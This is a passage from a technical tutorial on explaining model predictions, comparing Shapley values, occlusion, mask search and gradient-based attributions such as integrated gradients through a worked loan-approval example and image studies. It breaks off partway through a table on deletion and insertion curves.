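The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B, 2/3 for C and 0 for D.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this way of dividing the credit meets four conditions. The shares must add up to v(all features) − v(nothing), interchangeable features must get equal shares, a feature that never changes the score must get nothing, and when two scores are added, each feature's share of the total must be the sum of its shares of the two scores. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which we can follow for the loan.

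1. Write the loan score as a combination of simpler scores, each of which is 1 when certain features are all present and 0 otherwise. Here it equals (A and B) + C − (A and B and C).
2. The first three conditions leave only one way to divide each simple score, which is equally among the features it needs.
3. The last condition lets us combine the shares. A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

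Any table of scores can be broken up this way, so the conditions determine the shares for every model. With more than about 20 features, evaluating every set usually takes too long, so programs sample random orders or fit the weighted linear model to a sample of sets.

### What Shapley values hide about the sets

The Shapley values correctly rank the guarantor first and assign zero to the postcode, which occlusion could not do. But they don't show whether the guarantor was sufficient for the approval, necessary for it, or both.

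Suppose a second lender approves applicants if they have a guarantor and either a steady income or low debt. Both lenders approve the same applicant, who has all four features.

| | First lender: (A and B) or C | Second lender: (A or B) and C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal guaranteed sufficient sets | {C}, {A, B} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Minimal contrastive sets | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C}, {A, B} |
| Indispensable features | none | C |
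| Occlusion scores (A, B, C, D) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Include-one scores | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0 |

The two lenders have identical Shapley values, although the first would still approve an applicant who lost the guarantor and the second would not. The sufficient sets of one lender are the contrastive sets of the other, because the second lender approves an applicant with a given set of features exactly when the first would refuse someone who had every feature except those. Adding features in some order for the second lender therefore gives the same changes as removing them in that order for the first, but with the opposite sign. Removing features in one order reverses the changes from adding them in the opposite order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders, so it is the same for both lenders. The Banzhaf values are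 identical for much the same reason.

Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is the most complete of these summaries, because it accounts for interactions and divides the whole score among the features. That is true for sharing credit, but a single occlusion score is more useful to someone who wants to know what would happen without the guarantor.

### Searching for a mask

Another approach is to search directly for a small region that matters. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a blurred version, a constant colour or noise. They define two searches. The deletion search minimizes

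λ × amount deleted + score of the picture after deletion

and the preservation search minimizes

λ × amount kept − score of what is kept

where λ sets the price of using more pixels. Deletion looks for a small necessary set and preservation for a small sufficient one.

We can check this on the first lender's approval, using whole features, zeros as replacements and λ = 0.2. Deleting A and C gives an objective of 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, compared with 1 for deleting nothing and 1.2 for deleting only C. The best deletions are {A, C} and {B, C}, the minimal contrastive sets. Keeping only C gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which is lower than the −0.6 for keeping A and B, so the best set to preserve is the minimum sufficient set. Both results depend on λ. If λ were above 0.5, deleting two features would give an objective above 1, and deleting nothing would be best.

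A photograph has too many possible masks to compare them all, so Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask and improve it by gradient descent, usually in 300 steps. The search can remove several regions together, so it can find regions that back each other up, which occlusion would miss, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest mask.

One of their deletion masks for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They then blurred each object by hand and found that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They attribute this to the training photographs of chocolate sauce containing more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. Even if that explanation is wrong, the check by hand is good evidence that the prediction depended on the spoon.

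Fong and Vedaldi call the spoon and similar regions "minimally sufficient parts", but they found these regions by deletion. Deleting the spoon lowered the score for chocolate sauce, which doesn't show that a spoon alone would make the network predict chocolate sauce.

#### Smallest sufficient and smallest destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the two targets clearer names, the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. The first is the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the second is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

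In their example photograph of several seals, the sufficient region contains part of one seal's face, including the whiskers. The network is over 90% confident from this region alone, though a person might struggle to recognise it. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the seals, which are backups for one another, like the guarantor and the combination of income and low debt.

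Dabkowski and Gal want a single mask M that does both jobs. They minimize

λ₁ × roughness of M + λ₂ × average of M − log(p_keep) + λ₃ × (p_remove)^λ₄

where p_keep is the probability of the class when the network sees only the region M, and p_remove is its probability when M is missing. The second term keeps the region small. The third rewards sufficiency and the fourth rewards necessity, the two conditions that Covert and Lee use to define truly important features in their lectures.

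The exponent λ₄ is below 1 so that the search keeps lowering p_remove even when it is already low. In the ImageNet experiments, λ₃ was 5 and λ₄ was 0.3. With these values, lowering p_remove from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by about 0.63, compared with 0.045 if the exponent were 1.

#### Masks that fool the network

A mask has thousands of adjustable values, and the deletion search accepts any pattern that lowers the score, whether or not it hides the object. Fong and Vedaldi found one mask that added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole uncovered. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly, yet the network no longer recognises the cat. Such patterns are off-distribution, so the network's outputs for them can be badly wrong. A mask like this is an adversarial example, an input designed to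 fool a model, and doesn't show where the cat is.

The roughness term penalizes a fine pattern much more than one solid region of the same size. Dabkowski and Gal measure roughness by total variation, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. A row of four pixels with the mask 1, 1, 0, 0 has a roughness of 1, while 1, 0, 1, 0 has a roughness of 3, although both keep half the pixels.

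Fong and Vedaldi use a similar penalty. They also learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold, and they shift the image slightly at random during the search so that a pattern that works only in one exact position loses its effect. To test the masks, they smoothed them further, turned them into black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The shapes quickly lowered the scores with all three kinds of replacement, although the search had used only blurring. This is fairly strong evidence that the masks cover regions that matter, because such simple shapes can't carry a fine adversarial pattern.

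The penalty makes masks smooth, so they can't fit small details. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method gave poor maps for very small objects.

Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network to produce the masks, using 250,000 images and the loss above. Because this network has to find masks that work for many pictures, it is harder for it to exploit a quirk of one of them. Each time it removes a region, a new random replacement fills the space, half the time a strong blur and otherwise a random colour with noise. The network can process more than a hundred images per second.

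Its masks for two different classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, look very similar and closely follow the outlines of objects. This could be because both classifiers use the whole object, or because the masking network has learned to outline objects. Outlining a whole dog usually gives a low loss even if the classifier mainly uses the dog's face, since keeping the whole dog usually preserves the prediction "dog" and removing it usually destroys that prediction.

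### Patch size, segments and replacement values

All these methods require someone to decide what counts as one feature, and that choice can change the scores. In the loan example, if the form combined income and debt into a single "affordability" feature, the first lender's rule would be "affordability or guarantor", and each feature would have a Shapley value of 1/2. The guarantor's Shapley value would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, although the lender's decisions would be the same. Banzhaf values only partly avoid this problem. The combined feature gets the sum of the two original values, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, but the guarantor's value still falls, from 3/4 to 1/2.

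Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes across the same photograph, and the resulting attribution map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. A small square usually leaves enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it. Covert and Lee consider a setting a problem when it strongly affects the result but has no clearly right value, and they give the size of the occluded region as an example.

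#### Flooded land in radar images

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) systematically tested these choices on a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images by labeling every pixel as water or background. They used about 450 images, each 512 by 512 pixels, from Sen1Floods11, a dataset covering eleven floods.

Each region's score was the average drop in the predicted probability of water when that region alone was altered. The average covered the area that the network had labelled as water, excluding the altered region, so a positive score means that the region helped the network recognise water elsewhere in the image.

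The regions were squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, with or without overlap, or superpixels, which are irregular segments that follow the edges in an image. A 128-pixel square covers a sixteenth of the image, so it changed the prediction far more than a small one did. But it often covered both a river and its banks, and its single score couldn't show which mattered. Superpixels of a suitable size followed the rivers better. Small squares gave the most detailed maps but take a lot of computation. Without overlap, an image takes 4,096 runs with the smallest squares and 16 with the largest.

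Schlegel and Hänsch also compared five replacements.

- **The lowest value in the image.** Water reflects little radar back to the satellite, so this makes any region look like extremely smooth water. Nearly all scores were positive, and background usually scored higher than water.
- **The average background value.** The results varied greatly between images.
- **A constant drawn from the surrounding pixels.** On average, the maps resembled those for the background value.
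- **A patch from another image.** These maps also resembled those for the background value, with a sharper contrast between water and land.
- **The same pixels in random order.** The highest scores were along the water's edge.

With the average background value, even the sign of the scores changed between groups of images.

| Water in the image | Scores of water regions | Scores of background regions |
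|---|---|---|
| Almost everywhere | negative | near zero or positive |
| Large areas, mainly wide rivers | positive | negative |
| Moderate, mainly narrow rivers | negative | near zero or negative |
| Little, in thin branches and fragments | negative | near zero or negative |
| A few tiny spots | positive | near zero or negative |

The reversals are real, but the study can't show that they are as closely tied to the amount of water as the table suggests. Schlegel and Hänsch formed the five groups by eye from a plot of seven properties. Four of those properties were averages and spreads of the scores, so the groups will naturally differ in their scores.

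To test which maps reflected the network's behavior, the researchers removed the highest-scoring regions first and tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true water and is 1 for a perfect match. For maps made with the lowest value, the score stayed near 0.8 for a long time, dropping sharply only after about 60% of the regions were removed in the wettest images and 85% to 95% in two of the drier groups. For maps made with the background value, it fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removals in images with wide rivers, and to a similar level within the first 10% in images with a few tiny spots. In the other three groups, it dropped late.

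In each case, the drop came when the removals reached the water. Such a drop is hard to avoid, because the test replaced water with the average background value and then checked how much water the network still found. A map that copied the network's own water labels would do well. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect a similar problem with the maps made by shuffling pixels, which scored well on images with small fragments of water. Shuffling highlights edges, and small fragments are mostly edge, so these maps may have ranked the water first only for its edges.

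The test also covered only 44 images, about nine per group on average, and a single network. This is too little evidence to identify the best replacement, and Schlegel and Hänsch don't claim to have found it. But the maps disagree regardless of the test. Someone who used the lowest value would conclude that the network relies mainly on land, while someone who shuffled the pixels would conclude that it relies on shorelines.

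Three of the five replacements largely agreed, but mostly because they made nearly the same change to the image. Most of the dataset is land, so a value from the surroundings or a patch from another image usually looks like background too. Their agreement is therefore little reason to trust the result.

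## Why gradient attributions can disagree with removal

Unlike occlusion scores, raw gradients don't depend on what replaces the removed input or where the patches are placed, and one backward pass computes them for every feature. But gradient methods can rank features quite differently from removal methods, even for functions simple enough to check by hand.

### Gradients at one point and along a path

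The raw gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as each feature changes. Some methods report only the size of this rate, which hides whether the feature counted for or against the prediction.

Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

The gradient's entry for feature i is ∂f/∂x_i. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, interpret the product x_i · ∂f/∂x_i as an estimate of how much the model's output would drop if we set feature i to zero. The estimate replaces the model with its tangent at x and follows that line to x_i = 0.

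Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages many gradients. All features move together in a straight line from a baseline r to their actual values, and each feature gets

(x_i − r_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line

A program estimates the average from 20 to 300 points on the line.

The score f = uv² is 9 when u = 1 and v = 3. Its gradient there is v² = 9 for u and 2uv = 6 for v. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages the gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). At a fraction t of the way along this line, the input is (t, 3t) and the gradients are 9t² and 6t². The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average gradients are 3 and 2. Multiplying them by the feature values gives attributions of 3 for u and 6 for v.

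| Method | u | v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 9 | 6 | – |
| Gradient times input | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Occlusion score, with zeros | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The raw gradient ranks u first, gradient times input and integrated gradients rank v first, and occlusion ranks the two equally. Only the integrated gradients attributions add up to the score. They always sum to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness.

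An identity from Ancona and colleagues shows how these methods are related:

occlusion score of i = x_i × the average of ∂f/∂x_i as feature i *alone* moves from 0 to x_i

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up a rate of change over a distance gives the total change. In the example, v moves from 0 to 3 while u stays at 1. The gradient 2v rises steadily from 0 to 6, so its average is 3. Multiplying that average by the distance v moves, which is also 3, gives the occlusion score of 9.

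For a smooth model, occlusion can also be computed from gradients. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the input being explained, occlusion averages the gradient as one feature changes, and integrated gradients averages it as all the features change together. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, similarly describe Shapley values as an average over every path that changes one feature at a time. The methods can disagree when the gradient varies across the points they use.

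### Small changes and large ones

Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple case with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the raw gradient and gradient times input both give the feature no importance. But setting x to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the occlusion score is 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, and the average of 1/2 is multiplied by x = 2.

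When an input contains plenty of evidence for a class, slightly reducing that evidence may not change the model's output. Researchers call this saturation. Part of the effect comes from the last step of a classifier. If a two-class model uses a sigmoid to turn a logit into a probability p, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. It shrinks every feature's gradient by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ranking. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can flatten the response to one feature and not to another. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients then tend to highlight irrelevant features, as in a photograph of a fireboat.

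A gradient can also be far too large. Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

The gradient for x₁ is always 1, while the gradient for x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), which can reach 10. At those points, the raw gradient ranks x₂ first by a factor of ten. But the x₂ term in the score, 0.01 sin(1000x₂), stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so replacing x₂ can't change the score by more than 0.02.

Averaging the gradient along a path removes such a ripple in theory, but a program that averages over a finite number of points may not remove it. Suppose x₂ is 0.1π and the program uses 50 evenly spaced points. Each point then falls on a peak of the cosine, so the program gives x₂ an attribution of 10 × 0.1π, or about 3.14, when the correct value is 0. Checking that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(r) would reveal the error. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that uses molecular models with known inner workings, traces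 a gradient spike through a network. A tiny change to an atom outside the relevant motif passed through successive activations to the output, which gave the atom a positive gradient and contributed to an unfaithful result from integrated gradients.

SmoothGrad, a popular remedy, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey note that this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at x is the average score of the noisy copies. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the ripple's gradient averages to almost zero. But many versions of SmoothGrad take absolute values before averaging, so the positive and negative slopes can't cancel, and x₂ keeps an attribution of about 6.4, compared with 1 for x₁.

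Averaging gradients over noisy inputs helps with saturation only if some of those inputs fall where the curve isn't flat. In the example with x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never takes x below 1, so the average gradient stays near 0. A standard deviation of 1 raises it to 0.16.

### A rate is not a contribution

Even when a model has no curves at all, the raw gradient can reverse the ranking that removal gives. Ancona and colleagues imagine a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

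capital = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

| Investment | Amount | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | $100,000 | 1.05 | $105,000 |
| x₂ | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |

(Their text misprints the last figure as $1,000, but their total of $115,000 is right.) An investor deciding where to put another dollar should use the gradient, which points to x₂. Someone who asks where the capital came from needs the last column, which also shows how much the prediction falls if we remove each investment.

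In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) call the rate "sensitivity" and the contribution "saliency". Ancona and colleagues call them "local" and "global" attributions, although both are local in the sense used so far because they explain a single prediction.

Raw gradients also depend on units. If we record x₂ in thousands of dollars, its gradient becomes 10,000, although the model's predictions are the same. The product of the gradient and the amount doesn't change, because the amount falls from 1,000 to 1. To compare the raw gradients of income and age, we have to choose a scale for each, such as its standard deviation or its full range. Hama and colleagues note that neither choice accounts for the particular input and baseline.

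### Features that act together

The loan rule has no gradient until we extend it to values between 0 and 1. The simplest extension of (A and B) or C is

f = ab + c − abc

which gives the lender's decision whenever a, b and c are 0 or 1. Its gradient is b(1 − c) for a steady income, a(1 − c) for low debt and 1 − ab for the guarantor. For the approved applicant, all three are zero.

The single-feature occlusion scores are also zero, so gradients and removal agree here, and neither shows that the applicant qualifies in two ways. Both are zero because changing one feature leaves the applicant the other route to approval. Saturation isn't the cause, since this f is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, and its gradient with respect to that feature stays the same all the way to zero.

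Integrated gradients moves all three features together, from (0, 0, 0) through (t, t, t) to (1, 1, 1).

| Feature | Gradient at (t, t, t) | Average over the path |
|---|---|---|
| A, steady income | t(1 − t) | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 |
| B, low debt | t(1 − t) | 1/6 |
| C, guarantor | 1 − t² | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 |

These are the Shapley values from the previous section. They match because of a theorem by Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses to compute Shapley values. At (t, t, t), the gradient for a feature equals the average effect of adding it when each other feature is already present with probability t. If every feature is added at a random time between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely, and when one feature is added at time t, each of the others is already present with probability t. Averaging the gradient over t therefore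 gives the same result as averaging the feature's effect over all orders.

The theorem requires this particular extension, in which f is a straight line in each feature separately. For other functions, integrated gradients can differ from every removal score. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros. Since x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

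The choice is less subjective for questions about necessity. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the threshold is 0.5 and zero is an allowed value, x₂ is necessary for the decision, yet its integrated gradients attribution is zero. That attribution does reflect the fact that x₂ could fall from 3 to 1 without changing the score.

The raw gradient does better for the refused applicant with low debt but no steady income and no guarantor. At a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the gradient is 1 for income, 0 for debt and 1 for the guarantor, so it identifies the only two single changes that would lead to approval. Gradient times input misses both changes and gives zero for all three features, because the two with nonzero gradients have the value 0. Occlusion with zeros also gives zero for all three.

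### Logits, probabilities and decisions

Gradient maps often explain a logit, while an occlusion map may explain a probability, and this difference alone can make the two disagree. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but none of the probabilities.

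Suppose a lender's network has the logit 2x₁ for approval and 0 for refusal. The probability of approval is

e^(2x₁) / (e^(2x₁) + e⁰)

Adding 5x₂ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^(5x₂) cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of the approval logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so x₂ now looks more important than x₁, although it has no effect on any probability.

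Removal has the same problem if it uses the same logit. With x₁ = x₂ = 1, setting x₂ to zero lowers the approval logit from 7 to 2. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy, as well as or instead of logits, when testing explanations by removing pixels. Using the difference between two logits also avoids the problem, since a shared term cancels there too.

Ordinary training doesn't rule out such shared terms, because its loss depends only on the probabilities. To explain why gradient maps nevertheless look sensible, Srinivas and Fleuret treat the logit for "dog" as a measure, up to a constant, of how typical the picture is of dog photographs. The gradient then shows which changes would make the picture more typical. When they trained networks to model typical images better, the gradient maps became clearer, and when they trained networks to model them less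 well, the maps got worse. The training that made the maps clearer also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a clear gradient map may reflect what the network has learned about how dogs look, which need not be what it uses to tell dogs from cats.

A model's decision is constant on each side of the threshold, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it doesn't exist. A gradient can therefore describe only the score that the threshold is applied to, while sufficient and contrastive sets concern the decision.

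### Words and yes/no features

A word such as "good" can't change by a tiny amount, so gradient methods use its embedding, the list of numbers that a language model turns it into. The gradient of the model's score with respect to the embedding is also a list of numbers, and Bastings and Filippova describe two ways to reduce it to one number per word. The first takes the gradient's length, which measures sensitivity. The second, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and adds up the results.

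Gradient length and gradient times input can give very different scores for the same word. If a word has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient there is (0.5, −1), the gradient has a length of about 1.12, but gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. The model is sensitive to changes at that position, but gradient times input gives the word a score of zero. Removal can set the embedding to zero or delete the word from the sentence. Neither is the kind of small change a gradient measures, and most points between an embedding and zero don't correspond to any word.

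Covert and Lee conclude that gradient methods make sense only for continuous features. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, also call them invalid for features that take only two values. The loan example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the lender's software computes

ab + c − abc + d(1 − d)

where d stands for the postcode. The last term is zero whenever d is 0 or 1, so the software makes the same decision as before for all 16 possible applicants. But the gradient of that term is 1 − 2d, which is −1 at d = 1. For the approved applicant, the postcode is now the only feature with a gradient other than zero.

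Integrated gradients gives the postcode an attribution of 0, because 1 − 2t averages to zero over the path, but other extensions distort its attributions. If the software computes a²b + c − a²bc, every applicant still gets the same decision, but the attributions change from 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to 1/6, 1/12 and 3/4. Removal gives identical results for all these versions if it uses only values that the features can actually take.

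Hama and colleagues discuss three ways to apply integrated gradients to yes/no features. The first, which they call casting, feeds the trained model fractions such as 0.5. The second interpolates between the model's outputs for real inputs, as ab + c − abc does, but it needs 2^*m* outputs for *m* features. The third lets each feature jump from 0 to 1 somewhere along the path, which requires choosing one of *m*! possible orders for the jumps. They recommend casting because it is fast and most software already allows it. Casting works well only if the model gives sensible outputs at fractions it never saw in training.

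### When the methods agree

For a linear model, the gradient for feature i is a fixed weight w_i, so its average along any path is also w_i. When the baseline is zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion therefore all give w_i × x_i. The raw gradient gives only w_i, as in the investment example.

Ancona and colleagues argue that full agreement also requires a linear model. Their test is whether the attributions of any group of features add up to the drop in score when we remove the whole group. In a linear model, they do. According to their proof, any nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals, so one number per feature can't match both the separate drops and the joint one.

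The effects of removing features one at a time can add up to the effect of removing them together even when a model is curved. With 3u + v² at u = 1 and v = 3, removing u lowers the score by 3, removing v lowers it by 9, and removing both lowers it by 12. The effects fail to add up only when features interact. In an additive model, where each feature contributes a separate term, occlusion and integrated gradients agree exactly if they use the same baseline. Shapley values agree with them too because, as Hama and colleagues note, changing a feature then has the same effect whatever the others are. For gradient times input to agree as well, each term must also be linear. In the example, it gives v an attribution of 18, twice the effect of removing v.

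Logistic regression passes the output of a linear model through a sigmoid curve to get a probability. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion then give different scores, but they rank the features in the same order, from those that raise the probability most to those that lower it most. The two gradient methods multiply every w_i × x_i by the same factor, and a feature with a larger w_i × x_i always gets a larger occlusion score.

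For other models, the gap between gradient times input and occlusion depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose that, as feature i moves between 0 and x_i, its gradient changes by at most M per unit. At a distance *s* from x_i, the gradient is within M*s* of its value at x_i. Adding up these errors over the whole distance gives

|gradient times input − occlusion score| ≤ M × x_i² / 2

For v in uv², M is 2 and x_i is 3, so the limit is 9, which equals the difference between 18 and 9. The estimate is good for small steps and gentle curves because the limit is then small, but we usually don't know M for a large network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a similar but more general argument that users learn nothing new from common local explanations if the model could be any function, but that these explanations become informative once we can assume the model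 is simple or robust.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) found in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zero in ReLU networks without biases. A bias is a fixed number that most networks add inside each layer. Without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the score by the same number. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from zero to x, so its average equals its value at x and the two methods agree. More generally, if multiplying the input by α multiplies the score by α^k, gradient times input is *k* times as large as integrated gradients. In the uv² table, *k* is 3.

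Even then, both gradient methods can still disagree with removal. For example, min(x₁, x₂) doubles when both inputs double, but for the input (1, 3) both gradient methods give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, while occlusion gives each a score of 1.

### What gradients offer in return

The most practical argument for gradients is that they take less compute. Bastings and Filippova note that removing each of *n* words in turn takes *n* + 1 runs of a model, while a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, removing each pixel in turn takes 50,177 runs. Integrated gradients takes a few hundred runs at most, or just one forward and backward pass in the networks without biases that Hesse and colleagues propose. To explain house prices predicted from 38 features, Hama and colleagues used 500 points on the path for integrated gradients and 120,000 samples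 for KernelSHAP.

The computational advantage of gradients shrinks when the features are large. An image cut into 196 patches needs only 197 runs, about as many as integrated gradients. Gradients can also guide a search for sufficient sets, and removal can then be used to check the results. Carter and colleagues used this faster search on ImageNet photographs.

Integrated gradients also handles saturation, because its path includes the part of the curve where the score changes. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that its inputs are also less strange than those used for Shapley values, which require mixtures of the input and the baseline, some of them very unlike the training data. A path from a black image only brightens the photograph gradually. But very dark photographs may be as far from the training data as photographs with missing patches. Sarpong and Commey note that the early part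 of a path from zero can also lie outside the training data, where training has not shaped the gradients.

The attributions also depend on the path chosen from the baseline to the input. For the score x₁x₂, the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the straight path gives each feature 1/2. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₂ the full credit of 1, because the score stays at zero until x₂ begins to rise. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Shapley values, which average over several paths, also treat them equally.

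Gradient attributions suit questions about small changes. An engineer may want to know which pixels make a network vulnerable to sensor noise, and an attacker looks for the smallest alteration that changes a prediction. In the saturation example, the gradient of zero at x = 2 is the right answer for both. Removing the feature would measure the effect of a change that the engineer doesn't expect or the attacker can't make.

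Removal can also miss a feature that a gradient detects. Han and colleagues give an example with a sine wave. If the score is sin(πx) and x is 1, the score is 0, and setting x to 0 leaves it at 0. Occlusion with zeros therefore shows no effect, although the gradient at x = 1 is −π and the score would be 1 at x = 0.5. This weakness comes from using a single replacement value, and trying more would reveal the effect.

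Han and colleagues put gradient and removal methods into one framework, in which each method approximates the model with a simpler one, usually linear, across some set of altered inputs. Raw gradients use tiny changes, integrated gradients uses scaled copies of the input, and occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that an approximation good for one set of altered inputs must be bad for another, unless the original model is simple enough to match everywhere. The proof is that if no simple model fits everywhere, the chosen one has a large error at some input, and we can pick a set of altered inputs that includes that input.

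So asking for the best explanation makes little sense unless we specify which changes matter. Han and colleagues still recommend raw gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous features, because on a linear model these return the model's weights, while the usual forms of occlusion and integrated gradients return the weights times the input. That is a good reason only if we want the weights, and a person asking where the $115,000 came from wants the weights times the input.

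### Which explanations are more stable?

If two inputs are almost the same and a model treats them almost identically, we might expect similar explanations. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, work out when removal methods meet this expectation. They assume that the model's score changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. With fixed or marginal replacements, the occlusion scores, Shapley values and Banzhaf values then satisfy

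change in the attributions ≤ 2√d × L × change in the input

where *d* is the number of features and both changes are ordinary straight-line distances. For occlusion, we can see why. Each score is the difference between two outputs of the model. If the input moves by a distance *s*, each output changes by at most L*s*, so their difference changes by at most 2L*s*. Combining *d* such changes into one distance adds the factor √d.

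A similar guarantee for raw gradients requires the gradient itself to change slowly, and a limit on how fast the score changes doesn't ensure that. In the saturation example, the score never changes faster than x does. But when x moves from 0.999 to 1.001, the gradient drops from 1 to 0, while the occlusion score rises only from 0.999 to 1.

Averaging gradients along a path doesn't always remove the disagreement. For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients gives the features attributions of 1 and 0 at the input (1, 1.001), but 0 and 1 at (1.001, 1). This tiny change in the input moves all the attribution from one feature to the other, although the occlusion scores are 1 and 1 for both inputs.

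Conditional removal is less stable than other kinds of removal because changing the kept features also changes which replacements are likely. Lin and colleagues therefore replace L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the score and M limits how quickly the distribution of replacements can change. For two normally distributed features with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, their formula gives M ≈ 1.54. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the added term is about 3.1, compared with zero when the features are independent.

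The comparison is similar when the model changes and the input stays the same. Lin and colleagues show that these removal attributions change by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the two models' scores. Gradients have no such limit. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x₂) to any model changes its score by at most 0.01 and an occlusion score by at most 0.02, but it can change the gradient by 10. Someone could therefore disguise what a model relies on by altering its gradients while leaving its predictions almost unchanged.

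Removal-based explanations can also be manipulated if they use unrealistic inputs. With fixed or marginal replacements, the guarantee applies only if the two models agree on all inputs, including combinations that no real applicant has. A dishonest lender could manipulate the explanation by changing the model's behaviour on those combinations alone. Conditional removal resists this better because the models need to agree only on realistic inputs.

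Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far too cautious, because L is the model's steepest slope anywhere. With 100 features and L = 1, the attributions could in theory change 20 times as much as the input. The limits also don't show that a stable explanation is a good one, since a method that assigned zero to every feature would always give the same attributions.

In experiments on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues found that Shapley values changed less when they trained the networks with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. Earlier work had found that weight decay also stabilises gradients, so training a smoother model makes both removal-based and gradient explanations more stable. The formula for the gap between gradient times input and occlusion implies that the two should also be closer when the model's gradients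 change more slowly.

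## Tests that compare gradient and removal methods

Gradient and removal methods can rank the same features differently, so a test of which ranking better describes a real model would help. The most common tests can't compare the methods fairly because they score an explanation by removing features.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose an explanation ranks the pixels of a photograph by importance. An insertion curve records the model's score for its original prediction as we restore pixels to a blank or blurred picture, starting with the top-ranked ones. A deletion curve records the same score as we remove pixels from the full picture in the same order. A good ranking should give a large area under the insertion curve and a small area under the deletion curve. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both curves with RISE.

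For the approved loan applicant, with zeros as replacements, each area is the average of four scores.

| Ranking | Scores as features return | Insertion area | Scores as features go | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
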